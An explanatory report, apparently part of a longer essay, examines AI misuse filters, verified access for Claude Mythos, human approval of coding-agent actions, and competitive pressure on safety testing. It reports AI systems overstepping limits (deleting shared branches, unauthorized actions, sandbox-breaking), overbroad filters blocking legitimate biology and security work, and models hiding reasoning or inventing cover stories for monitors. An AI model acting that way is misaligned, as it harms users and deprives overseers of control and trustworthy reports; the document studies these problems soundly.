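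| Filter design | Computing cost, with the older design as 100 | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and reply (older design) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, expensive filter for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a filter and the probe combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The bottom row comes from a month-long trial that began on December 1, 2025 and used real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In this "shadow" deployment, the filter ran alongside the live service to test what it would block. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

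The newest design needs much less compute. If the older design added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, the newest would add less than 1%, although Anthropic measured the two on different models. The gain for users is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a sevenfold improvement. In their own comparison, however, the older design refused 0.073%, so the improvement is about a third, and two of the other designs refused less than the newest. Anthropic seems to have accepted slightly more refusals than with those two designs in return for a stronger filter that uses much less compute.

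These figures also include every refusal, right or wrong. To find the false-positive rate, someone would have to read a sample of the blocked requests and judge which were legitimate.

### One model under two names

Anthropic's newest models are a good test of how much broader filters hinder legitimate use. Since June 2026, the company has released the same underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026), Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to all users. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

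Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2's filters block penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), writing code that exploits a security flaw, and most biology research. An older model answers these requests instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology), an arrangement Anthropic calls a fallback.

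The first version, Fable 5, had much broader filters. When Anthropic launched it in June, the company wrote that it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Anthropic has narrowed the filters three times since.

| 2026 | What changed | Anthropic's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| June (Fable 5) | Most biology and chemistry and many cybersecurity requests went to an older model | Fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions |
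| August | Fable answered more everyday health, clinical and educational questions | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September (Fable 5.1) | Fable could look for security flaws, but not write exploits for them | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, the coding product |
| November (Fable 5.2) | The filters blocked fewer requests, with safeguards that Anthropic calls as robust as before | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 (60% fewer in cybersecurity, 40% in biology) |

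If the reductions multiply, Fable now blocks about 9% as many biology requests as at launch and 16% as many cybersecurity requests. These estimates are rough, because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and the November figures come from early testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the September change as 60% fewer false positives, but attributes part of it to a new rule allowing searches for security flaws. Those searches were prohibited before, so the earlier blocks on them were not false positives.

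The 5% figure at launch is a hundred times Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05%, partly because it counts whole sessions and theirs counts single requests. If a session contains 20 requests, each with a 0.05% chance of a block, the chance of at least one block is about 1%. The rest of the gap probably comes from Fable's much wider range of blocked subjects.

Comparing two forms of the same model also shows how safeguards affect performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. When Fable's cybersecurity filter intervened, Opus 4.8 completed the task instead. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) attributes the 5.1-point gap to the effect of cybersecurity safeguards on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. That seems a fair reading of this one test, though chance could account for some of the difference.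 The loss falls only on programmers whose tasks trigger the filter, so for them it is much larger than the average suggests.

### Who bears the errors

Fallbacks also affect some users far more than the average suggests. More than 95% of Fable 5's early sessions had no fallback, but Anthropic had launched it with almost all biology queries blocked, so biologists could expect a fallback nearly every time they asked about their field. Researchers soon complained, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

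In August, Fable still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design questions to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Later that month, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists, but biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to Opus-class models.

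Security researchers have a similar problem because their work requires them to think like attackers. A hospital technician may need to prove that a flaw is exploitable before managers will pay to fix it. Fable will help find the flaw but will pass the task of writing the proof to a weaker model, while a skilled criminal can write the exploit without help.

Some of the early errors also affected patients and parents. The August update covered questions about interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms, which implies that the first filter had often caught such questions. Patients and parents are less likely than professionals to know why the answer changed, or to have a colleague they can ask instead.

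People who write in less-served languages may face both kinds of error more often, with filters missing threats or mistaking idioms for them. Filters learn from examples, and developers have far more of these in English than in Amharic or Quechua. The higher error rate is inferred from how filters learn, not measured. The published refusal rates are averages over all traffic, so they could look good even if filters worked poorly for one group of speakers.

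### Partial answers, explanations and appeals

A chatbot can often answer part of a risky question. If a parent asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a child, it can give the maximum dose on the packet, urge a call to a poison line if the child has already had more, and leave out anything that would help a poisoner. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced training for such answers, which it calls "safe completions". The training rewards the model for being as helpful as it safely can, so its answer does not have to depend on a guess about whether the user is innocent. This works very well for the parent but less well for a virologist, who may have needed only the omitted detail.

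Anthropic's fallback also gives users a partial answer. The company says this is a far better experience than a refusal, and it tells users when the fallback occurs. That notice can keep them from mistaking the weaker answer for the best the model can do, but they still don't know what the stronger model would have added. Naming the subject that triggered the filter would help them decide whether to ask a specialist, apply for access or accept the answer.

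Appeals are slower, so an appeal over a single request will rarely help the person who makes it. A parent with a feverish child, for example, cannot wait two days for a ruling. An appeal can help later users if staff use the complaint to correct the filter. Anthropic has asked users for such feedback and had experts review its revised biology rules.

### Verified access for professionals

Professionals can wait a few days if approval then lasts for months, which makes verification a better fit for them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

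- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, with a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. The target is two weeks, but high demand was making reviews slower.
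- **Specialized Access** covers testing of critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government and sets no deadline.

All three tiers include Mythos, so an independent researcher on a paid plan can get it, although Anthropic's launch announcement mentions only organisations. Approved users may still run into blocks on work their tier allows. Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also judges the new application.

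Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's equivalent, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is narrower than Anthropic's cybersecurity scheme. It is for select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, so a biologist who works alone would have no obvious way to get access. OpenAI looks at the institutions' biosafety and security controls, among other things. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

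Verification confirms who users are, but not what they intend. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Requiring a university post would not have excluded these people. Verification does make misuse riskier for users, because Anthropic knows their names and can look at what happened. Being able to link activity to a named person is a reason to keep some monitoring after approval, but it is also the main source of the privacy problem.

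### Age prediction

Age prediction applies the same idea to teenagers, without asking for documents first. A company estimates from an account's history and behaviour whether the user is probably under 18, then sets stricter rules for topics such as sexual role play and self-harm. OpenAI began using it in ChatGPT in January 2026. An adult misclassified as a teenager can confirm their age with a selfie or an identity document.

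Users flagged by an age-prediction system are more likely to be flagged correctly than those flagged by a weapons filter, because teenagers are more common than people seeking help with weapons. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million adult users and 10 million under 18, and the system identifies 90% of the teenagers but misjudges 3% of the adults. It would put 9 million teenagers and 3 million adults under the stricter rules, so three in four of the people under those rules would be teenagers. But a mistake affects every conversation until the user corrects it, and the 3 million adults would have to choose between a restricted service and proving their age. Another 1 million teenagers would remain under the adult rules.

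Age is only a rough guide to what someone needs. A 17-year-old mother needs a correct paracetamol dose as much as a 35-year-old does. Stricter rules for teenagers should therefore target particular harms without restricting medical safety information.

### Exclusion, privacy and gatekeeping

Verified access favours people who already have credentials. A small testing firm with neither a recognised accreditation nor recent credit for finding a flaw can get Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers and shows evidence of recent work. These are sensible signs of a real business, but a talented newcomer may have none of them. People on Claude's free plan cannot apply. Access has also depended on nationality. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, although Anthropic said it was working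 with the US government to widen access.

Safeguards also reduce some users' privacy more than others'. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic began storing all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It said it would not train models on the data and would log every time a person viewed it. By September it was letting eligible businesses opt out of storage while it built a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud. Individual researchers in the lowest tier have no such arrangement, and they give Anthropic both a passport and a record of sensitive work.

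Anthropic also competes with some of the applicants it vets. Its enterprise customers can use Mythos through Claude Security, Anthropic's own product for finding flaws in code, even if they are outside the verification programme. An outside firm needs separate approval for each product it builds with Mythos, and cannot yet offer one that lets customers prompt the model directly. The difference has a safety reason, because Anthropic controls how its own product uses Mythos. It is still uncomfortable for one company to set the rules, judge the applicants and sell a rival service, especially when it can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

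The harms that safeguards are meant to prevent could be far worse than a rejected application. With its filters on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, though nobody was trying to get round the filters in those tests. In another test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Both defenders and attackers can use that ability. Because the gap between the two models is modest, sending a request to an Opus model is a smaller loss to honest users than one might fear, and probably a smaller obstacle to skilled attackers too. Nobody has shown how many attacks the filters have prevented.

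Anthropic's broad filters also let most people use Fable sooner. The company estimated that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The early release clearly benefited users such as programmers and accountants, but biologists bore much of the burden and had no say in the decision.

The two-version arrangement seems better than giving everyone the unrestricted model or giving it to nobody, at least while dangerous uses are this hard to separate from legitimate ones. It would be easier to defend if Anthropic had specialists label a regular sample of blocked requests and published the share that were legitimate, by profession and language. Rejected applicants also need someone outside the company who can overturn a decision, because reapplying after seven days sends them back to the people who turned them down.

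## Can the person using an AI agent be relied on to check it?

Companies use filters that block requests whether or not the user agrees, but with agents they have also relied on the user as a safeguard. The agent asks for permission before it acts, so that a person can stop a mistake. These mistakes can be hard to spot. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

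In both cases the agent was trying to help, and the command looked like a sensible next step. A user who read it closely could have stopped it, but users often don't read closely.

### What designers and safety teams want from oversight

Human-centred designers favour oversight because they want people to stay in charge of the technology they use. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, accepts that AI systems may become more like collaborators than tools, but insists that humans keep the leading role and the final say. Designers also want to protect people's attention. Microsoft's *Use guidelines for human-AI interaction* recommends products that leave users in control and respect their "values, goals, and attention". An approval prompt gives the user some control but takes some attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent's default settings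 required approval for every command and file change, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

Safety teams favour oversight because a person may notice a problem that the designers didn't foresee. *Science of Safe AI* calls on designers of control systems, such as those in aircraft, to make use of pilots and operators who can override the system in exceptional conditions. But it also says that an AI system should cause no harm "regardless of user behavior". A safety team can therefore count a person's approval as a safeguard only if it knows how often that person catches errors. A prompt that the user approves without reading fails by the standards of both human-centred design and safety, because it interrupts the user's work without protecting anyone.

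Two tendencies make people likely to approve an agent's requests without reading them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without looking for signs that it is wrong, or despite seeing them. It can affect even the first request of the day. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that develops as people approve many requests.

### Why asking less often can catch more

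Suppose an agent asks permission for every action, and the user reads 10% of the prompts and recognises 80% of the dangerous actions among those. The user then catches 8% of all dangerous actions (0.10 × 0.80).

Now suppose the agent asks only about the actions that look riskiest, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones. With fewer prompts, the user reads 70% of them and still recognises 80% of the dangerous actions they read about. The user therefore catches 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80, or about 50%, of all dangerous actions. The table shows what happens to 1,000 dangerous actions in each case. All the numbers are invented.

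| | Agent asks about every action | Agent asks only about the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| User never sees a prompt | 0 | 100 |
| User sees the prompt but doesn't read it | 900 | 270 |
| User reads it but misses the danger | 20 | 126 |
| User catches the danger | 80 | 504 |

The second arrangement also takes the user less effort. If the agent performs 200 actions a day and 20 of them look risky, the user reads 20 prompts a day under the first arrangement and 14 under the second. The user would have to read 126 of the 200 daily prompts (63%) under the first arrangement, which asks about every action, to catch as many dangerous actions as under the second.

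The agent doesn't need to be especially good at picking out risky actions for this to work. With the same reading rates, asking about everything does better only if the agent misses more than six in seven dangerous actions. But a safety team would still want evidence for the 90%, because nobody gets a chance to stop the 100 actions in the top row. The 70% is also an assumption about human behaviour, and may be too high.

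### How often users approve

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which is more informative. They may often reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous, but they have to read it to know that. People seem to engage more when asked what they want than when asked whether a particular command is safe.

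Many users also find ways to avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether. So prompting users too often can result in no human check, which is worse for safety than prompting them rarely.

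Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer whose engineers hated having to watch for approval prompts. The company would not let them skip permissions because the security and legal risks were too great. One engineer, Kai, built a prototype that sent only sensitive actions to a person for review.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also tested how well people supervise a coding agent. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a specially built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command could run during the study.

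Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but not why five in six testers missed the danger early on, when they had seen few prompts. Automation bias may be part of the reason. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may have cared little about damage to a project that wasn't theirs. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, though they call for different remedies, such as fewer prompts for people who are tired and clearer prompts for people who don't understand the commands.

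The result also suggests that the invented example may be too optimistic. If users checked rare prompts no better than these testers checked early ones, they would catch 17% of the 90% they saw, or about 15% of dangerous actions instead of 50%. Users might do better with rare prompts, because a rare prompt is a sign that something unusual is happening, but this experiment did not test them.

Human review added very little to the automated check. The check alone blocked 937 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

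People may still add something in other cases. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so an automated check could recognise them without knowing what the user wanted. But whether a command to delete old branches is right depends on what the user meant. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and it missed 17% of them. In most of these misses, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic acknowledged that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression".

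Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work. An AI model also graded the harm.

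The company had a commercial reason to welcome these results. It published them when it made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers, and reported that business users of the mode completed about 25% more code changes. The experiment's design is still reasonable, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be due to chance. An outside group should repeat the experiment with people working on their own projects, who have more to lose.

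### Older research on people working with AI

Earlier research had already suggested that adding a person does not always improve a decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, and results were better when people were creating something, such as text. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

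These experiments predate today's agents, and in most of them a person made one final decision after seeing the AI's advice. A person can make such a decision worse by overruling good advice. An approval system can avoid this if either the person or the automated check can block an action and the other can't overrule the block. The person then can't let through a dangerous action that the check has caught, although they may start to rely on the check and read even less.

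The meta-analysis suggests giving people the decisions they are better at. For example, a user of a coding agent is better than any automated check at identifying which branches they meant, but is unlikely to be better at spotting a dangerous command after approving 50 others.

### Designs that need less attention

A household purchase shows how the main remedies differ. Suppose a parent lets an agent reorder medicines from an online pharmacy. In Britain, paracetamol syrup usually contains 120 mg per 5 ml spoonful for infants and 250 mg for children over six. The agent orders the stronger syrup for a two-year-old. If the parent gives the usual spoonful, the child gets more than twice the intended amount.

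| Remedy | In this case | What the parent has to do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only at consequential steps | The agent compares prices freely but asks before it pays | Read one prompt carefully | The prompt shows the price, and the parent checks only that |
| Make actions reversible | The pharmacy holds the order for two hours | Notice the mistake in time | The parent doesn't look until the bottle arrives |
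| Give a plain summary | "Stronger than your last order: for children over six" | Read and understand one line | The summary leaves out the change in strength |
| Set limits in advance | The agent can buy only products on the parent's list | Make the list and keep it up to date | The usual syrup is out of stock, so the parent gets nothing |

Kai now has the agent ask him only at consequential steps. He uses auto mode for the code he writes, but when the agent reviews a colleague's work for him, he checks each review himself, which makes sense because a mistake there affects other people. Anthropic likewise still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This approach works only if the agent reliably asks when it should, and OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had failed to check back with users.

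When an agent's actions can be undone, the user can check the finished work instead of approving each step. In auto mode, Claude Code can edit files inside a project without a check on each edit, because version-control software records every change and can restore the old text. An email agent could similarly save drafts instead of sending messages. But nobody can recall a confidential file once a stranger has downloaded it, so some actions still need a check beforehand.

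Plain summaries help when users don't understand what they are approving. A line such as "This deletes 40 files from the shared server and you cannot get them back" is easier to judge than a command full of abbreviations. But the summary must be accurate. Anthropic lists honest mistakes among the causes of dangerous actions, such as an agent mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. If that agent also writes the summary, it will probably repeat the error. Ordinary software should therefore fill in the facts it can look up, such as the number of files and who owns them.

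Limits set in advance don't depend on the user paying attention when the agent acts. They resemble the operating rules of a nuclear plant or the lockout on a patient's pain pump. In programming, the usual method is a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps an agent away from other files and systems. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new ability, and a task that needs the internet breaks the isolation.

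These remedies work best together. If limits prevent 60% of the dangerous actions in the earlier example and the user catches half of the rest, the two together stop 80%. If the user catches only 15% of the rest, they still stop 66%. This is a good reason to begin with limits and use prompts for what the limits can't cover, because a team that begins with prompts depends much more on a tired person reading them.

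### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has proposed giving the model more of the responsibility. On September 14, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for MAI models, which Microsoft develops itself. As Hennis's *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (2026) explains, the code's central rule is that a model must fail at its task if succeeding would "meaningfully violate" the code.

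The draft requires models to accept interruption, correction and shutdown, and forbids them to hide what they have done from human auditors. Before working alone, an agent must have an agreed stopping condition, and it needs new authorisation to continue past it. Microsoft also expects a model with access to a computer system to have only the privileges it needs. Instructions that the model finds in a file or on a web page carry no authority. The model must show people any operation with lasting effects before carrying it out.

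Only the last of these depends on somebody reading a prompt. The stopping condition and the restricted privileges still work when the user is away, so the draft fits the evidence on human attention better than a rule that only requires a person to approve important actions.

Microsoft's rule about failing will sometimes annoy users. If the pharmacy agent can complete an order only by giving a false age for the child, it should stop and report the problem, even if the parent would rather have the medicine. Hennis advises organisations to warn their service desks that a model that refuses to finish a job may be working as designed. Designers can reduce the annoyance by having the agent explain what stopped it, save its work and suggest what the person could do next.

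Microsoft describes the draft code as a "north star", not a guarantee of how its models perform today. In September it was not using the draft to train models, and it planned a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027. The code doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts, so a programmer using GitHub Copilot, which includes an MAI model, could get different protection depending on which model answers. Developers will also have to decide what counts as a "meaningful" violation before they can test whether a model stops at the right point.

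### Does oversight shift the blame to users?

Critics of human oversight can object that it protects companies more than users. A company adds an "approve" button, the user clicks it hundreds of times, and when something goes wrong, the company can point out that the user agreed. The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX were likewise in charge of its automatic system in name only.

Microsoft's draft gives this objection some support. It ranks the code first, operators' policies second and users' preferences third. Operators are the organisations and individuals that build products on Microsoft's models, and they "assume responsibility" for using the models appropriately. Hennis points out that the ranking governs only how the models behave, and doesn't change anyone's duties under law or contract. Still, a small firm that builds a pharmacy agent could have to answer for a model it didn't train and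 can't inspect.

The best argument for keeping users in the decision is that removing them would also take away their control. Only the parent knows which child the medicine is for, and only the programmer knows which branches were old. Some users also ask for plainly reckless things, and a company shouldn't take all the blame when a person has read a clear warning and gone ahead.

This reply justifies asking users what they want, but not relying on them to inspect every command. A person can fairly be held responsible for a decision if they had the information, the time and a real chance to say no. Someone approving the 51st technical prompt of the afternoon has little of any of these. Anthropic acknowledges that frequent prompts put the burden of review on users and make them more likely to miss something important.

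A company that knows this can't honestly treat a click as proof that a person checked the action. If its own tests show that users catch 14% of planted errors, it should assume that rate in its safety case, and other safeguards must deal with the rest. In the pharmacy case, the parent would be responsible for saying which child needs the medicine, and the firm that built the agent would have to make sure that a change of strength can't go through just because the parent clicked "yes" without reading.

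## How does commercial pressure affect testing and release?

Testing a model against the ways people use it takes time, and a rival can launch while the tests are running. A company that waits may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't. Careful companies can therefore hurry, even if each would prefer that all of them took longer.

### A release game for two companies

Suppose two companies have each built a new model, and each must choose whether to release it now or test it for two more months. The invented scores below show how well each company does, taking into account its profit, reputation and wish to avoid harm.

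| | Rival waits | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | Company 3, rival 3 | Company 0, rival 4 |
| Company ships | Company 4, rival 0 | Company 1, rival 1 |

If the rival waits, the company gets 4 by shipping and 3 by waiting. If the rival ships, it gets 1 by shipping and 0 by waiting. Shipping is better either way, so both companies ship and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither company is greedy.

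A penalty can change the result by making waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. Suppose each company expects to lose 2 by shipping early, through fines or lost customers. If the rival waits, shipping is now worth 2, compared with 3 for waiting, and if the rival ships, it is worth −1, compared with 0 for waiting.

Waiting is better only if the expected penalty, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, is more than 1. A fine of 20 is enough if the company has a 10% chance of paying it, which makes the expected penalty 2, but not if the chance is 4%, which makes it 0.8. The penalty must also apply to both companies. If only one faces it, that company waits and gets 0 while the other ships and gets 4.

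The two companies in this game choose once, whereas real developers release models every few months and remember what their rivals did. Suppose each company waits as long as the other does, but always ships early once the other has done so. The first company to ship early gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Waiting is the better choice if the company values each round more than a third as much as the one before. But each company must be able to see whether its rival has cut testing short. Waiting also stops being the better choice if a company thinks the next model will decide the race, because it then has no later rounds to lose.

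Real choices are also less stark. A company can ship after one month of testing, release a model only to selected customers, or keep it for its own staff. The table also has no score for the public, which may suffer much of the harm.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a company can change the scores by example, which he calls a "race to the top". Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. If recruits and customers reward caution enough, waiting becomes the better choice without a fine. Amodei concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to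 exactly this: Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for more powerful AI along with the race for better practices. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the commentator who publishes as thezvi.)

### Shorter tests

In *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024), the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's staff had squeezed tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date set by management. One person said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

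The Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), which cited eight people familiar with OpenAI's tests, reported that testers of GPT-4 had six months, while some testers of a later model, o3, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

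Both newspaper reports rely on anonymous sources, who may have grievances. But in its replies, OpenAI defended the quality of the tests more than their length. METR, which tested o3 before its release, also wrote on the record that it had done so in a relatively short time.

Automation works well for tests that use prepared questions, since a computer can run thousands of them overnight, but it is a poor substitute for an expert looking for a danger that nobody has yet written a question about, or for a study of how tired parents misread a reply. In the paracetamol safety case, 3,000 clean test conversations supported a limit of one dangerous answer in 1,000. If pharmacists must check each conversation and have time for only 300, a clean result supports a limit of one in 100, so the evidence is ten times weaker even though the team followed its method correctly.

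### Late and missing system cards

Outsiders can check publication dates more easily than what happened inside a company. OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that compiles reports from the web, at the start of February 2025 and published its system card about three weeks later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its card in mid-April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August.

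When a model card is late, readers cannot tell whether the company tested the model late or only wrote up the results late. Until the card appears, customers rely on the model without seeing the evidence. Google and OpenAI both promised the White House in 2023 to report on significant new models, but a company can decide for itself when that promise applies by labelling a model "experimental" or "not frontier".

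Even a company in a hurry can publish on time. OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, the day it launched the models the card describes.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Some frontier safety frameworks let a company relax its safeguards in response to a rival's actions. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

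A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar exception to the company's promise to pause. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would be adding little to a risk that already existed.

In February 2026 Anthropic made rivals' conduct much more central to the policy, but press accounts differ on how. The Next Web reported that the new version commits the company only to matching competitors' safety efforts. According to TBPN Digest (2026), the new version lets Anthropic release models it considers dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones. Under the policy's own wording, which Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* quotes from Axios, Anthropic will hold back dangerous AI "until and unless we no longer believe we ...".

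Under that wording, Anthropic still has a duty to delay, but only while it has a significant lead by its own judgment, which is when waiting would harm its competitive position least. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the clause will seldom require a delay. Even if rivals catch up, Anthropic would still have to defend the release in a Risk Report, so Atlas Daily's conclusion that "all bets are off" at that point goes too far.

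An Anthropic spokeswoman told Time that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, while discussion of safety had made little progress at the federal level. She said the company's policy change was unrelated to its dispute with the Pentagon over military and surveillance uses of Claude. In terms of the game, Anthropic was refusing to promise to accept a score of 0. That is understandable, but a public promise to wait is one of the few ways to persuade a rival that waiting is safe, and Anthropic's rivals now have less reason to expect it to wait.

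### What employees fear

The best evidence that staff feel this pressure is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026. It says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. The statement does not accuse any company of skipping a test.

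The anonymous evidence is more alarming but harder to assess. Mills's Axios report of November 24, *AI employees sound alarm* (2026), cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe that the companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Researchers with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them.

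Two dozen sources are too many to dismiss as one unhappy team. But some of them work outside the two companies, and people who talk to reporters are not a random sample, so the report cannot show how many employees share the fear. The fear about profits is also a prediction, not an account of an actual decision. Anthropic's alignment lead had publicly said much the same in September, at least about the pace of development, writing that it was becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

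In response, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and mentioned it had delayed pretraining a recent model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

### The pauses of 2026

The companies did hold back several times in 2026, at some cost to themselves.

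| Announced | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Reason it gave | What went on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, with no end date | The Hugging Face breach and signs that Astra had Critical cyber capability | Smaller training runs and tests |
| September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks; new product features | Two incidents reported in late July | Security and safeguards work |
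| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Work on later versions from the same base model |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models | Security, alignment and filters against misuse | Smaller-scale research |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how much the August measures slowed work and added to computing needs. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. Many jobs involving Astra stayed on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. If monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

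Anthropic was slower to admit that it had paused. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported on August 19 that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). These dates suggest that the pause had probably already begun when Anthropic made its earlier statement. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before going back (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

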